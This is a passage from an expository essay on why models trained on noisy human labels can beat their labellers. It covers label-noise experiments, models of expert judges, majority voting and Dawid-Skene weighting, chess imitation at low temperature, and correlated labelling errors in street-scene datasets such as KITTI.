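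Each logarithm compares how often a label appears on images of a given digit with how often it appears overall, which is 10%. Dividing 2.3 by 0.044 gives about 52 noisy labels per clean one, so 60,000 noisy labels should be worth about 1,148 clean ones. In practice, it took about 1,000 clean labels to get a similar test error, so the estimate was quite good. About 12,000 of the 60,000 noisy labels are correct, but they are worth much less than 12,000 clean labels because nothing distinguishes them from the other 48,000. When only half the labels are wrong, the same formula gives 0.51 units, or between four and five noisy labels per clean one.

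### Why one label per image is enough

If ten people had labelled every image, a vote could have removed many of the random errors before training. But each image in this experiment had only one label. The network instead pools the labels of similar images, because it uses the same weights to process all of them.

Consider 100 similar images of a 7, with 80% of the labels wrong, at a point in training when the network gives every digit a probability of 0.10. About 20 of the images have the label "7", and about 9 have each of the other labels. For each image, gradient descent pushes up the score of the labelled digit by an amount proportional to 1 minus its probability, here 0.90. It pushes down every other digit's score in proportion to that digit's probability, here 0.10. The average pushes are:

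- "7": 0.20 × 0.90 − 0.80 × 0.10 = +0.10
- each other digit: 0.089 × 0.90 − 0.911 × 0.10 ≈ −0.01

The wrong labels mostly cancel out, and the network moves towards "7" for all 100 images, including the 80 with a different label.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) gives evidence of this cancellation. When the researchers averaged the adjustments over larger batches of images, wrong labels reduced the network's accuracy less. They also designed a loss function that simulates an infinitely large batch, and with it the network's accuracy did not fall as the proportion of wrong labels increased.

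In the most extreme test, the researchers added 100 randomly labelled digits for every clean one. A random label is right one time in ten, so on average 11 out of every 101 labels were correct, while each wrong digit had 10 labels. A convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy. However, the same image appeared many times with different labels, so the network could have combined the labels for each image. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test with a smaller set of 2,500 clean images and a new image for every noisy label, and got essentially the same results.

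Pooling labels requires enough similar images. If 80% of labels are wrong and there are 500 similar images of a 7, we would expect 100 labels of "7" and about 44 of each other digit. The chance that any wrong digit is more common than "7" is then less than one in 10,000. With only ten similar images, at least one wrong digit will probably be as common as "7" or more common.

Rolnick and colleagues measured how much more training data a model needs as the share of random labels rises. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Counting the random labels, the training set grew 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000 examples, while the correct label's lead over each wrong label shrank from 1/11 to 1/51. This growth is close to the roughly 21-fold increase expected if the number of examples needed rises with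 the inverse square of the lead, as in Diochnos's result for two categories.

Pooling labels across similar images also requires that those images usually belong to the same category. It works well for handwritten digits because small changes to a 7 normally leave it a 7. It works less well for the rule that a cyclist with one foot on the ground counts as a pedestrian, because the correct label can depend on a few pixels around the shoe. A network that treats such images as alike will pool labels that ought to differ.

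A network's design partly determines which images it treats as alike. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so it can recognise a stroke that has moved a few pixels without learning it again. This tendency to treat shifted strokes as alike is built in before the network is trained on any labels. With 100 random labels per clean one, the convolutional network reached 91% accuracy, while a perceptron, which adds up weighted pixels, reached only 40%.

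A network can also learn useful visual features from images without labels. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a network trained in this way. They used human labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and chose a set in which 40% of the labels were wrong. The classifier was 95.7% accurate. The label errors were not purely random, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely label was wrong for at most about 4% of the images.

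### When the network memorises the errors

A network with enough weights can also lower its loss by storing the label of each training image. Baygorrea and Gomes trained a network with about 670,000 weights on 60,000 MNIST digits. They made 200 passes through the training set and checked the accuracy on new images after each pass.

| Wrong training labels | Best accuracy on new images | Average pass at which it peaked | Accuracy after 200 passes |
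| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% |

After five passes through training data with 80% wrong labels, the network still gave the correct digit for 83% of the mislabelled images. By the end of training, it reproduced the wrong labels for 96% of those images, and on new images it was no more accurate than its labels. Judging by its description, the network that Guan and colleagues used had at most about 50,000 weights, which probably made memorisation harder.

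*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) explains, with a proof for a two-layer convolutional network trained on artificial data, why the network learns the correct pattern first. Each example contains a signal common to its category and its own background noise. Early in training, the adjustments from correctly labelled examples combine to teach the network the shared signal, so it classifies even the mislabelled examples by their true category. Once the network fits the correctly labelled examples, they contribute little to the loss, and most further adjustments come from the mislabelled ones. The network can fit those only by memorising their individual background noise.

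Engineers can therefore avoid much of the damage by stopping training early. They don't need clean labels to decide when to stop, provided the errors are random and they have enough held-out examples. Diochnos's formula implies that a more accurate network will also tend to agree more often with noisy labels it was not trained on.

Memorising training images can affect a model's answers to new ones. The simplest case is a program that copies the label of the most similar training image. If 80% of the training labels are wrong, the program will be wrong on about 80% of new images too, because it copies one label instead of combining the labels of several similar images.

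In *Knowledge Distillation*, Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022) call such a program a sampler because its answers resemble random draws from the labels that images of that kind receive. They trained large networks on CIFAR-10 after making 20% of the labels wrong in a fixed pattern, for example by labelling a fifth of the cats as dogs. The networks reproduced this pattern on new images and were 81.3% accurate on average.

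Samplers can still be good teachers. Kaplun and colleagues had their networks label five million similar images, then trained student networks on those labels.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One teacher | 81.3% |
| Vote among ten teachers | 87.8% |
| Student of one teacher | 86.8% |
| Student of ten teachers, one chosen at random for each image | 90.0% |
| Student of ten teachers that vote on each image | 90.2% |

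This works because a sampler preserves the label frequencies. If it labels a fifth of the cats as dogs, "cat" is still its most common label for cats. The student learns from noisy labels, as its teacher did, but it has about a hundred times as many examples, so pooling them averages out more of the errors. Using several teachers helps further because they tend to make different mistakes.

Kaplun and colleagues also show why a network might become a sampler before it can find the most frequent label. If people call a single image a cat 51% of the time and a dog 49% of the time, a program can imitate a random labeller after seeing one label, by repeating that label. It would need thousands of labels to find out which one is more common.

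A model can memorise wrong labels and still learn the correct pattern. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) examined models trained on arithmetic problems in which about 80% of the answers were wrong. The models learned the correct rule internally, but fitting the wrong answers suppressed it in their output. Larger models still generalised better, provided the researchers configured training properly.

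A student can also beat a teacher whose errors come from limited capacity rather than chance. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the student has more capacity, its training penalises complexity more heavily or differently, or its training stops before it learns the teacher's errors. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analysed simple two-layer networks, where the stronger network is the wider one. Under idealised assumptions, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. For other stopping times and patterns to learn, they found the student may improve less on its teacher, or not at all.

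## Why can a model of one or many judges beat the judges?

Decades before anyone trained a neural network on millions of images, psychologists fitted simple formulas to experts' past judgements and found that a formula could be more accurate than the expert it was fitted to. Such a formula is a model of the judge. Because it has only a dozen weights, while a neural network may have millions, it is much easier to see where its advantage comes from.

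### One psychologist and eleven scores

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) analysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis (they had lost contact with reality) or neurosis (they were disturbed but still in contact with it). The psychologists had to tell the two groups apart using only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, which included scores for paranoia and depression.

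Goldberg then fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings:

predicted rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₁₁*x*₁₁

The *x*'s are the patient's scores. The *b*'s are weights, chosen to bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the psychologist's actual ratings. Goldberg didn't use the diagnoses to choose the weights, so the model could learn only from one person's opinions. He then compared the ratings and the predictions with the diagnoses, using the correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one.

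| | Psychologists | Their models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The gain is small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they were modelling, and the other four were behind by 0.01 or less. When Goldberg fitted each model to the psychologist's ratings of a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, the model was more accurate than the psychologist in 79% of the comparisons. When he used a tenth of the patients, about 86 people, it was more accurate in 72%.

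Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired, bored or distracted may rate the same scores differently on two occasions. These lapses are unrelated to the scores, so they largely cancel out when one fits a formula to hundreds of ratings, much as random label errors do in a neural network. The formula then applies the psychologist's own policy consistently to every patient. It's a little surprising that this was enough for the formula to do better, because psychologists at the time thought the important information lay in combinations of scores, which a formula that only adds scores up can't represent.

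### Did the model need the judge?

*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) casts doubt on this explanation. Dawes had given much the same explanation a year earlier, but he began to wonder whether the expert's weights mattered at all. He had an assistant build 10,000 linear models with random weights for each task. The assistant drew each weight from a bell curve and removed any minus sign. The only human knowledge left was the choice of variables and the direction of each, for example that a higher paranoia score counts towards psychosis.

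| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to the true outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
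| Value of drawn ellipses, under a made-up rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On average, the random models beat the judges on four of the five tasks and tied on the fifth. They also beat the average model of a judge on three tasks, and a model that weighted every variable equally beat that average model on all five.

Dawes's answer is that the exact weights make little difference. Suppose four uncorrelated variables predict an outcome, and the right formula gives two of them twice the weight of the others. A formula that doubles the wrong two still gives predictions that correlate 0.80 with those of the right formula. An expert's weights are therefore good enough, but so are most others with the right signs. Dawes did not entirely reject the idea that a model distils expertise, and the experts' weights did better than random ones on the psychosis and ellipse tasks.

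This result doesn't apply to images. Someone with a high paranoia score is more likely to be psychotic whatever their other scores are, but whether a bright pixel counts for or against "pedestrian" depends on the pixels around it. Nobody can say in advance which way each pixel should count, and a network with random weights is useless. Cunningham thinks this is why computers beat experts at weighing a handful of cues in the 1950s but took about 70 years to match people at many other judgements. The early tasks had fewer variables than examples, while an image has an enormous number of variables. A perception system therefore must learn far more from the labels than Goldberg's formulas did from the psychologists.

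### When does the judge win?

The lens model equation specifies when a model will beat its judge. The name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who compared the cues that a judge relies on to a lens between the judge and the world. To use the equation, one fits two linear formulas to the same cues. One predicts the true outcome and the other predicts the judge's ratings. Then

*r* = *G* *Rₑ* *Rₛ* + *C* √(1 − *Rₑ*²) √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

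where

- *r* is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the truth;
- *Rₑ* is the correlation between the truth and the formula that predicts it, or how far a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcome at all;
- *Rₛ* is the correlation between the ratings and the formula that predicts them, or how closely the judge sticks to a weighted sum;
- *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, or how well the judge's weighting matches the correct one;
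- *C* is the correlation between the two leftovers, the parts of the truth and of the ratings that the formulas fail to predict.

The equation adds up two ways in which ratings can match the truth. If we scale the ratings and the truth to a standard deviation of 1, the predictable part of the truth has a standard deviation of *Rₑ* and its leftover has a standard deviation of √(1 − *Rₑ*²). The same holds for the ratings, with *Rₛ* in place of *Rₑ*. The two predictable parts then contribute *G* *Rₑ* *Rₛ* to the correlation, and the two leftovers contribute the rest. There are no other terms because the leftovers are uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with both formulas' predictions.

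A model of the judge follows its own formula perfectly. Its *Rₛ* is therefore 1, the second term disappears, and what remains is

*r* of the model = *G* *Rₑ*

Take a judge with good weights (*G* = 0.9) and moderate values for the other two (*Rₑ* = *Rₛ* = 0.7). The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The judge's accuracy depends on *C*:

- If *C* = 0, it is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.44, and the model wins easily.
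- If *C* = 0.5, it is 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.51 ≈ 0.70, and the judge wins.

The two are level when *C* is about 0.37.

*C* measures valid knowledge that the model misses. A psychologist may know that a high paranoia score means something different in a patient who isn't depressed. A doctor may notice a patient's shaking hands, which nobody has recorded as a cue. Such knowledge also makes the judge depart from a weighted sum, so a low *Rₛ* doesn't by itself show that the judge is careless.

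Goldberg's psychologists had little of this extra knowledge, or at least little that helped. On average, *G* = 0.68, *Rₑ* = 0.46, *Rₛ* = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08, so the models' accuracy was 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31. The psychologists lost about 0.07 of this by departing from their own formulas, and their extra knowledge added back less than 0.05.

A neural network can represent combinations of cues, so it can capture much of what a linear formula leaves in *C*. But it can't capture knowledge that depends on information it doesn't receive, such as the later frames of a clip that the labellers replayed. A flexible network can also memorise the labellers' lapses, which a formula with 12 weights fitted to 861 ratings can hardly do.

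The equation measures accuracy only as correlation with the truth. Someone who overestimates every distance by exactly 10 metres has a perfect correlation, and a model of their judgements would reproduce that error. Goldberg also quotes a warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model copies any misconceptions its judges share.

### How often does the model win?

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies that covered 52 tasks and 1,110 models of judges. The models were more accurate than the judges on 42 of the tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07, but it varied a lot. When students predicted runners' marathon times, models of the students gained between 0.16 and 0.24. Models of meteorologists' temperature and rainfall forecasts gained nothing. In one study of people who estimated IQ from patients'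 responses to inkblots, the models' correlations were 0.14 to 0.19 lower than the people's.

The gain also seemed to depend on what counted as the right answer.

| Right answer | Example | Tasks | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective fact | Whether a company went bankrupt | 33 | 0.08 |
| Test score | A patient's IQ score | 15 | 0.07 |
| Someone's opinion | Another physician's assessment | 4 | 0.03 |

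Kaufmann and Wittmann had not expected models to do best on objective facts, because people usually get clearer feedback on facts and should judge them better. One possible explanation is that two physicians share habits that a linear formula misses. If one physician's opinion is the reference standard, the other gets credit for these habits even where they are wrong. If so, scoring a perception system against another labeller's opinion will tend to hide some of its advantage. But four tasks are very few, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely (0.01 to 0.14 for objective facts, and −0.19 to 0.25 for opinions). When Kaufmann and Wittmann adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished, the gap widened, with estimates of 0.10 for facts and 0.02 for opinions, and the gain on test scores vanished.

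It is less clear whether models help experts or novices more. The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, but a separate analysis that corrected for measurement error suggested that experts gained more. Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* is broader, covering 259 task environments from 78 papers. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann, it also found that models of judges generally work, though results differ widely between tasks.

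### Averaging and weighting many judges

Averaging several people's ratings can also remove individual lapses. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient, the correlation with the diagnosis was 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the average psychologist and 0.31 for the average model. A model fitted to these averaged ratings did slightly worse than the ratings themselves, at 0.33. In lens model terms, this is because averaging had already cancelled most of the lapses and raised *Rₛ* from 0.77 to 0.89. The model had few lapses left to remove, but it still lost the combinations of scores that the group had used correctly.

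The best single psychologist, at 0.39, still beat the group. In Cunningham's terms, averaging easily met the weak standard but not the strong one. Goldberg also tried to identify the best judge without knowing the diagnoses, but could not do so reliably from either how consistently a psychologist followed a formula or how closely they agreed with the group.

For categories, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. A vote works well when people are about equally good and make different mistakes, but weaker labellers can outvote a better one. Suppose one labeller is right 95% of the time on a two-way choice and four others are right 60% of the time, all independently. The majority of the five is right about 80% of the time, so the best labeller alone would be more accurate.

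If we know how reliable people are, we can weight their votes. Say the good labeller chooses "pedestrian" and the other four choose "cyclist", and the two are equally common. The probability of this pattern of votes is

- 0.95 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.024 if it is a pedestrian;
- 0.05 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.006 if it is a cyclist.

The odds are therefore almost four to one in favour of "pedestrian", although it lost the vote by four to one.

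The difficulty is to learn how reliable people are when nobody has the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this for medical records, where several clinicians may record different answers to the same question about a patient. Their method alternates between two calculations:

1. Start with provisional answers, for instance from a majority vote.
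2. Compare each person's answers with the provisional ones to estimate that person's error rates. These can differ by category, since someone may often mistake cyclists for pedestrians but rarely the reverse.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The method gives more weight to people who often agree with its current estimates of the answers, and this in turn changes the estimates. Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure, meaning that it reliably finds error rates that fit the recorded answers well. The estimated answers can still be wrong. If several people share a mistake, their agreement makes them look reliable, and the method may give them more weight.

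### Modelling 31 eye doctors separately

Guan and colleagues combined both ideas by modelling individual judges and weighting them. The doctors in their study graded photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, on a scale from 1 (no disease) to 5 (most severe). Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded a photograph again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time.

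The training set had 126,522 photographs, and most of the 54 doctors had graded only a small part of it. Guan and colleagues gave one network 31 outputs instead of training it on the average opinion about each photograph, as is usual. Thirty outputs each predicted the grades of one doctor who had graded at least 1,000 photographs, and the last predicted the grades of all the remaining doctors together. The outputs shared the rest of the network, including its visual features. If a doctor had not graded a photograph, training on it did not update that doctor's output.

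The researchers then froze this network and learned how much weight to give each modelled doctor. For each photograph, they combined the predictions for the doctors who hadn't graded it and adjusted the weights to bring the result closer to the grades from those who had. A modelled doctor gained weight by helping to predict colleagues' grades. One who made unusual mistakes could gain more than an equally accurate one who made typical mistakes, because different mistakes cancel out better.

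To test the networks, three retina specialists graded 3,547 other photographs and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

| Network | Photographs graded wrongly |
| --- | --- |
| One output, trained on the average opinion | 23.83% |
| One output, trained on labels adjusted for estimated reliability | 23.74% |
| 31 outputs, averaged equally | 21.86% |
| 31 outputs, with learned weights | 20.58% |
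| 31 outputs, with weights that depend on the photograph | 20.63% |

The best version made about 14% fewer errors than the network trained on the average opinion. More than half of the improvement came from modelling the doctors separately, before any weighting. Averaging Goldberg's 29 linear models, by contrast, gave exactly the same accuracy as one model of the averaged ratings. Guan and colleagues attribute their gain to the extra information in each training example, since the network has to predict each doctor's opinion. An average opinion also depends on which doctors happened to see the photograph, and a network without that information can only treat the differences as noise.

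The adjusted labels in the second row came from a later method in the tradition of Dawid and Skene, and they hardly helped. Weights that varied with the photograph were meant to let the network rely on different doctors for different cases, but they didn't help either, perhaps because the doctors' skills were too similar. The table shows that the way engineers combine labels from the same people can make a network noticeably better or worse. It doesn't compare the networks with the doctors, so we can't tell from it whether the best network outperformed a typical doctor.

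### A chess player better than its examples

Voting doesn't require a separate model of each person. A single network trained on many people's answers learns how often they give each one, and the most frequent answer is the one that would win a vote. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) shows that whether the network gives that answer depends on how its output is selected.

Suppose three chess players face the same kinds of positions and contribute equally many moves to the training data. They find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and when they miss it, each makes a different mistake. A model that imitates them perfectly learns the average of their habits, so it gives the best move a probability of 60%. If it picks its moves at random according to these probabilities, it finds the best move 60% of the time, less often than the best player does.

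This holds in general. If the program samples from the learned probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores:

score of the imitator = (1/*k*) × (score of expert 1 + … + score of expert *k*)

An average can't be higher than its largest value, so even with unlimited data, the imitator can do no better than match the best expert.

If the program always chooses the most likely move instead, it finds the best move every time in this example, because each of the three players' mistakes is less common. Zhang and colleagues prove that choosing the most likely answer can beat every expert in at least two situations. In one, a single expert usually knows the answer but sometimes answers at random. In the other, each expert knows a different area. Imagine ten players who each understand one type of position and choose randomly among 20 moves in the others. In any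 position, nine of the ten players are guessing, but the best move still gets a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 14.5%, and every other move gets 4.5%, so the most likely move is always the best one.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly a program favours likely answers. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the program samples from the learned probabilities. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, lowering *T* to 0.5 raises the first to about 0.66, and lowering it to 0.001 makes the first practically certain.

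To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks only to continue the written records of games from the chess site Lichess, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. Each network was trained only on games by players rated up to a certain level. The researchers then measured each network's rating over 300 games against a chess engine. A network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

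| Highest rating in the training games | Network's rating at very low temperature |
| --- | --- |
| 1000 | about 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no improvement on its players |

On rating scales of this kind, a player rated 1500 can expect to score roughly 95% against one rated 1000. The model's advantage disappeared at higher temperatures, as the theory predicts.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then make one terrible move. If different players blunder in different positions, the network's most likely move avoids most of these blunders.

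Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed to improve because its players' moves were less varied. They found less variety in stronger players' games, though they could measure it only in common positions, mainly in openings and endgames. In their view, someone rated 1000 plays like an erratic 1500 player, but someone rated 1500 doesn't play like an erratic 2000 player. The 1500 player is weaker than the 2000 player mostly because he or she understands less, and a vote can't supply the missing understanding. They therefore describe the effect as removing errors, and say it isn't evidence that a network can find solutions beyond human experts.

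Networks that classify images usually choose the most probable category anyway, so they already vote in this way.

### Which mechanisms could help a perception system?

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an imitator can outperform everyone it imitates. Cunningham has a similar list with two more.

| Cunningham | Abreu and colleagues | What it requires |
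| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Skill denoising | People make different mistakes |
| Specialisation | Skill selection | People mostly answer questions they know about |
| Interpolation | Skill generalisation | Different people's knowledge fits together in a regular way |
| Priors | – | The network's built-in assumptions suit the world better than people's do |
| Tacit knowledge | – | People can recognise more than they can explain or produce |

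Abreu and colleagues tested three ways a model can beat the experts it learns from, using simulated experts who wrote sentences about a fictional world. In the test of denoising, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it chose the most likely answer. When it sampled its answers, it did little better than a single expert.

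Selection can work even when most people share a misconception, provided that those who know better answer more often. In an example of Cunningham's, a paediatric radiologist labels children's scans and a veterinary radiologist labels animals'. Suppose each is right on 95% of the scans in their own field and 70% in the other's, or 82.5% overall on an equal mix. If each field's specialist supplies 90% of its labels, the labels are right 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 92.5% of the time, so a network could beat both radiologists even by sampling. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. If each specialist supplied only 10% of the labels in their own field, the labels would be right 72.5% of the time, less often than either radiologist.

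In Abreu and colleagues' simulation, the experts knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. People who write on the internet choose their subjects, so language models may get this benefit without any effort by engineers. Labellers usually label whatever images they receive, so a company that sends a photograph of an unusual farm vehicle to whoever is free gets no benefit from the one labeller who grew up on a farm.

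Generalisation means answering questions that none of the experts could answer. Suppose one person has recorded that a car needs 30 metres to stop on a dry road and 45 on a wet one, while another has recorded that worn tyres raise the dry-road distance to 36. If the effects add up, a network trained on both records can predict that the car needs 51 metres on a wet road with worn tyres. Neither person knew enough to predict this. If the effects don't add up, the network's prediction will be wrong.

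This was the hardest of the three in the simulation. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required one fact from each of two experts, such as where a person's employer is based when one expert knows the employer and the other knows the place. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. It got over 60% right when it wrote down the intermediate fact first, which split the question into two, each of which one of the experts could answer. Real labellers' knowledge is much messier than these fictional facts, so the percentages don't predict how well a perception system would do.

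There is less evidence for Cunningham's other two mechanisms. A network with better built-in assumptions might find signs of a dog that people overlook in blurred photographs, even if it learned only from human labels on clear ones. He presents this as a possibility that nobody had tested. The other mechanism, learning from people's tacit knowledge, mainly helps systems that produce things. People can judge a summary more easily than they can write a good one, so a system trained on their ratings can learn to write summaries that they prefer to human ones. People already use their tacit knowledge directly when they recognise a cyclist, so a perception system has less to gain from it.

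Cunningham argues that removing noise and combining specialists is enough for every standard except the super-strong one, where the machine must match whoever comes closest on each question. For numerical estimates, removing noise alone can sometimes meet even that standard, because an average can be exactly right when every individual estimate is wrong. A vote between categories, however, can only return an answer that somebody gave, so if every labeller would call a figure on a poster a pedestrian, the vote will too, however it is weighted.

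## When does a model inherit its teachers' mistakes?

A network averages out mistakes that differ from one labeller to the next, because they have no pattern it could learn. But if most labellers make the same mistake on the same kind of image, a network that imitates them well will learn that mistake.

Let *e*(*x*) be the probability that a labeller gives image *x* the wrong label. If errors are purely random, *e*(*x*) is the same for every image. If they depend on the input, it might be 2% for a pedestrian in daylight and 60% for one half hidden behind a van at dusk. With two categories, a network that gives the majority answer is right about every image for which *e*(*x*) is below 50%, however much *e*(*x*) varies between images. Above 50%, the wrong label is the more common one, so the network gives the wrong answer, and more labels from the same people only increase its confidence in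 that answer.

### A better average and worse hard cases

Suppose labellers decide whether an image contains a pedestrian. On 95% of images, each labeller is right with probability 0.9. The other 5% are hard, and each labeller is right about them with probability 0.3. The average labeller's accuracy is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87

A model that always gives the majority answer is right about all the ordinary images and none of the hard ones:

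0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

The model makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the average labeller, but it gets every hard image wrong, while a labeller gets 30% of them right. Out of 1,000 images, the labeller mislabels 95 ordinary ones and 35 hard ones, and the model mislabels only the 50 hard ones.

Both effects occur because always choosing the most frequent label removes the labellers' occasional mistakes on ordinary images and their occasional correct labels on hard ones.

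Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm the mistakes do. If a mistake on a hard image does *c* times as much harm as one on an ordinary image, the total harm is 95 + 35*c* for the labeller and 50*c* for the model, so the model is worse once *c* exceeds about 6.3. If the ordinary mistakes are mostly false alarms and the hard ones are mostly failures to detect people, *c* can easily be that high. The model also becomes less accurate overall than the labeller when hard images make up more than a quarter of the images it processes.

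### Why a larger panel helps so little

One possible remedy is to ask more people about each image. The table shows how often a majority vote is right in the same example, if labellers err independently on any given image. The last column shows how often it would be right if the same 13% of errors fell on images at random.

| Labellers per image | Ordinary images | Hard images | All images | All images, if errors fell at random |
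| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 87% | 87% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 95.0% | 98.2% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 7.8% | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |

Adding labellers beyond five hardly changes the overall accuracy of the vote, and each extra labeller makes it worse on hard images. This happens because the same images are hard for everyone, so the labellers' errors are correlated. Two labellers are both wrong on 3.4% of all images, twice the 1.7% we would expect if their errors were independent. A network pools the labels of similar images, so collecting more images with one label each has much the same effect as adding labellers.

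There is a similar limit for numerical estimates, such as the distance to a car. Suppose everyone's errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average of *n* estimates then has a variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging five people's labels reduces the error variance to 36% of one person's, and averaging a hundred people's reduces it to about 21%. It never falls below 20%, so an unlimited crowd is only as good as five people with independent errors.

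### What labellers miss in street scenes

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes filmed from a car. Several labellers drew a box around every person they could see. For each box, at least 11 people then answered whether it contained a real human, and at least 11 answered what the person was doing. The researchers multiplied the share who said "human" by the share who said the person was standing, walking or running, and treated the result as the probability that the box contained a pedestrian.

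The researchers' main finding is that 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. In 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian boxes, they found 97 pedestrians with no box and 109 with a badly placed one. They calculated the percentage by dividing the sum, 206, by 206 + 896. More than half of these errors were badly placed boxes. If we count only pedestrians with no box, the figure is about 10%.

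The 18% also leaves out people under 25 pixels tall, boxes with a probability below 0.8, and areas that KITTI marks as "don't care" because nobody labelled the objects there. With looser conditions, the number of errors rises to 862 and the percentage to 49%. The paper also reports that automatic error-finding methods missed 66% of label errors in the loosest test.

Most of the overlooked people were small in the image. Outside the "don't care" areas, 250 of the 341 overlooked pedestrians with a probability of at least 0.5 were under 40 pixels tall. The new labellers disagreed most about people who were far away, in poor light or partly hidden in a crowd.

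*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to KITTI's other categories and to three more image collections. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose unevenly, by 60% overall.

| KITTI category | Original boxes | Corrected boxes | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 28,742 | 46,984 | 63% |
| Pedestrian | 4,487 | 7,381 | 64% |
| Cyclist | 1,627 | 2,312 | 42% |
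| Sitting person | 222 | 1,030 | 364% |

These counts include the "don't care" areas, so much of the increase comes from a rule about what to label, not from carelessness. But the pattern is similar outside those areas. In the part of KITTI that the researchers set aside for training, they found 4,933 overlooked objects there, and 91% of them were under 40 pixels tall. Labellers rarely chose the wrong category for an object they had noticed. Cityscapes, another street dataset, had about 62,600 original boxes, and the researchers found 85 wrong categories and 5,249 missing boxes.

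Neither study tested whether a second group of labellers would repeat the original mistakes, so we have to infer from the pattern of errors which ones are random. Some probably are random. In the pedestrian study, 42 of the overlooked people were at least 40 pixels tall and almost everyone recognised them afterwards, which suggests that the first labeller had a lapse. Badly placed boxes also depend much less on size than missing ones do, although some have a systematic cause. When a person is half hidden, some labellers draw the box around the visible part and others draw it around where they think the whole body is. The missing boxes for distant, hidden and seated people look mostly systematic, because a labeller who overlooks one such person is likely to overlook the next.

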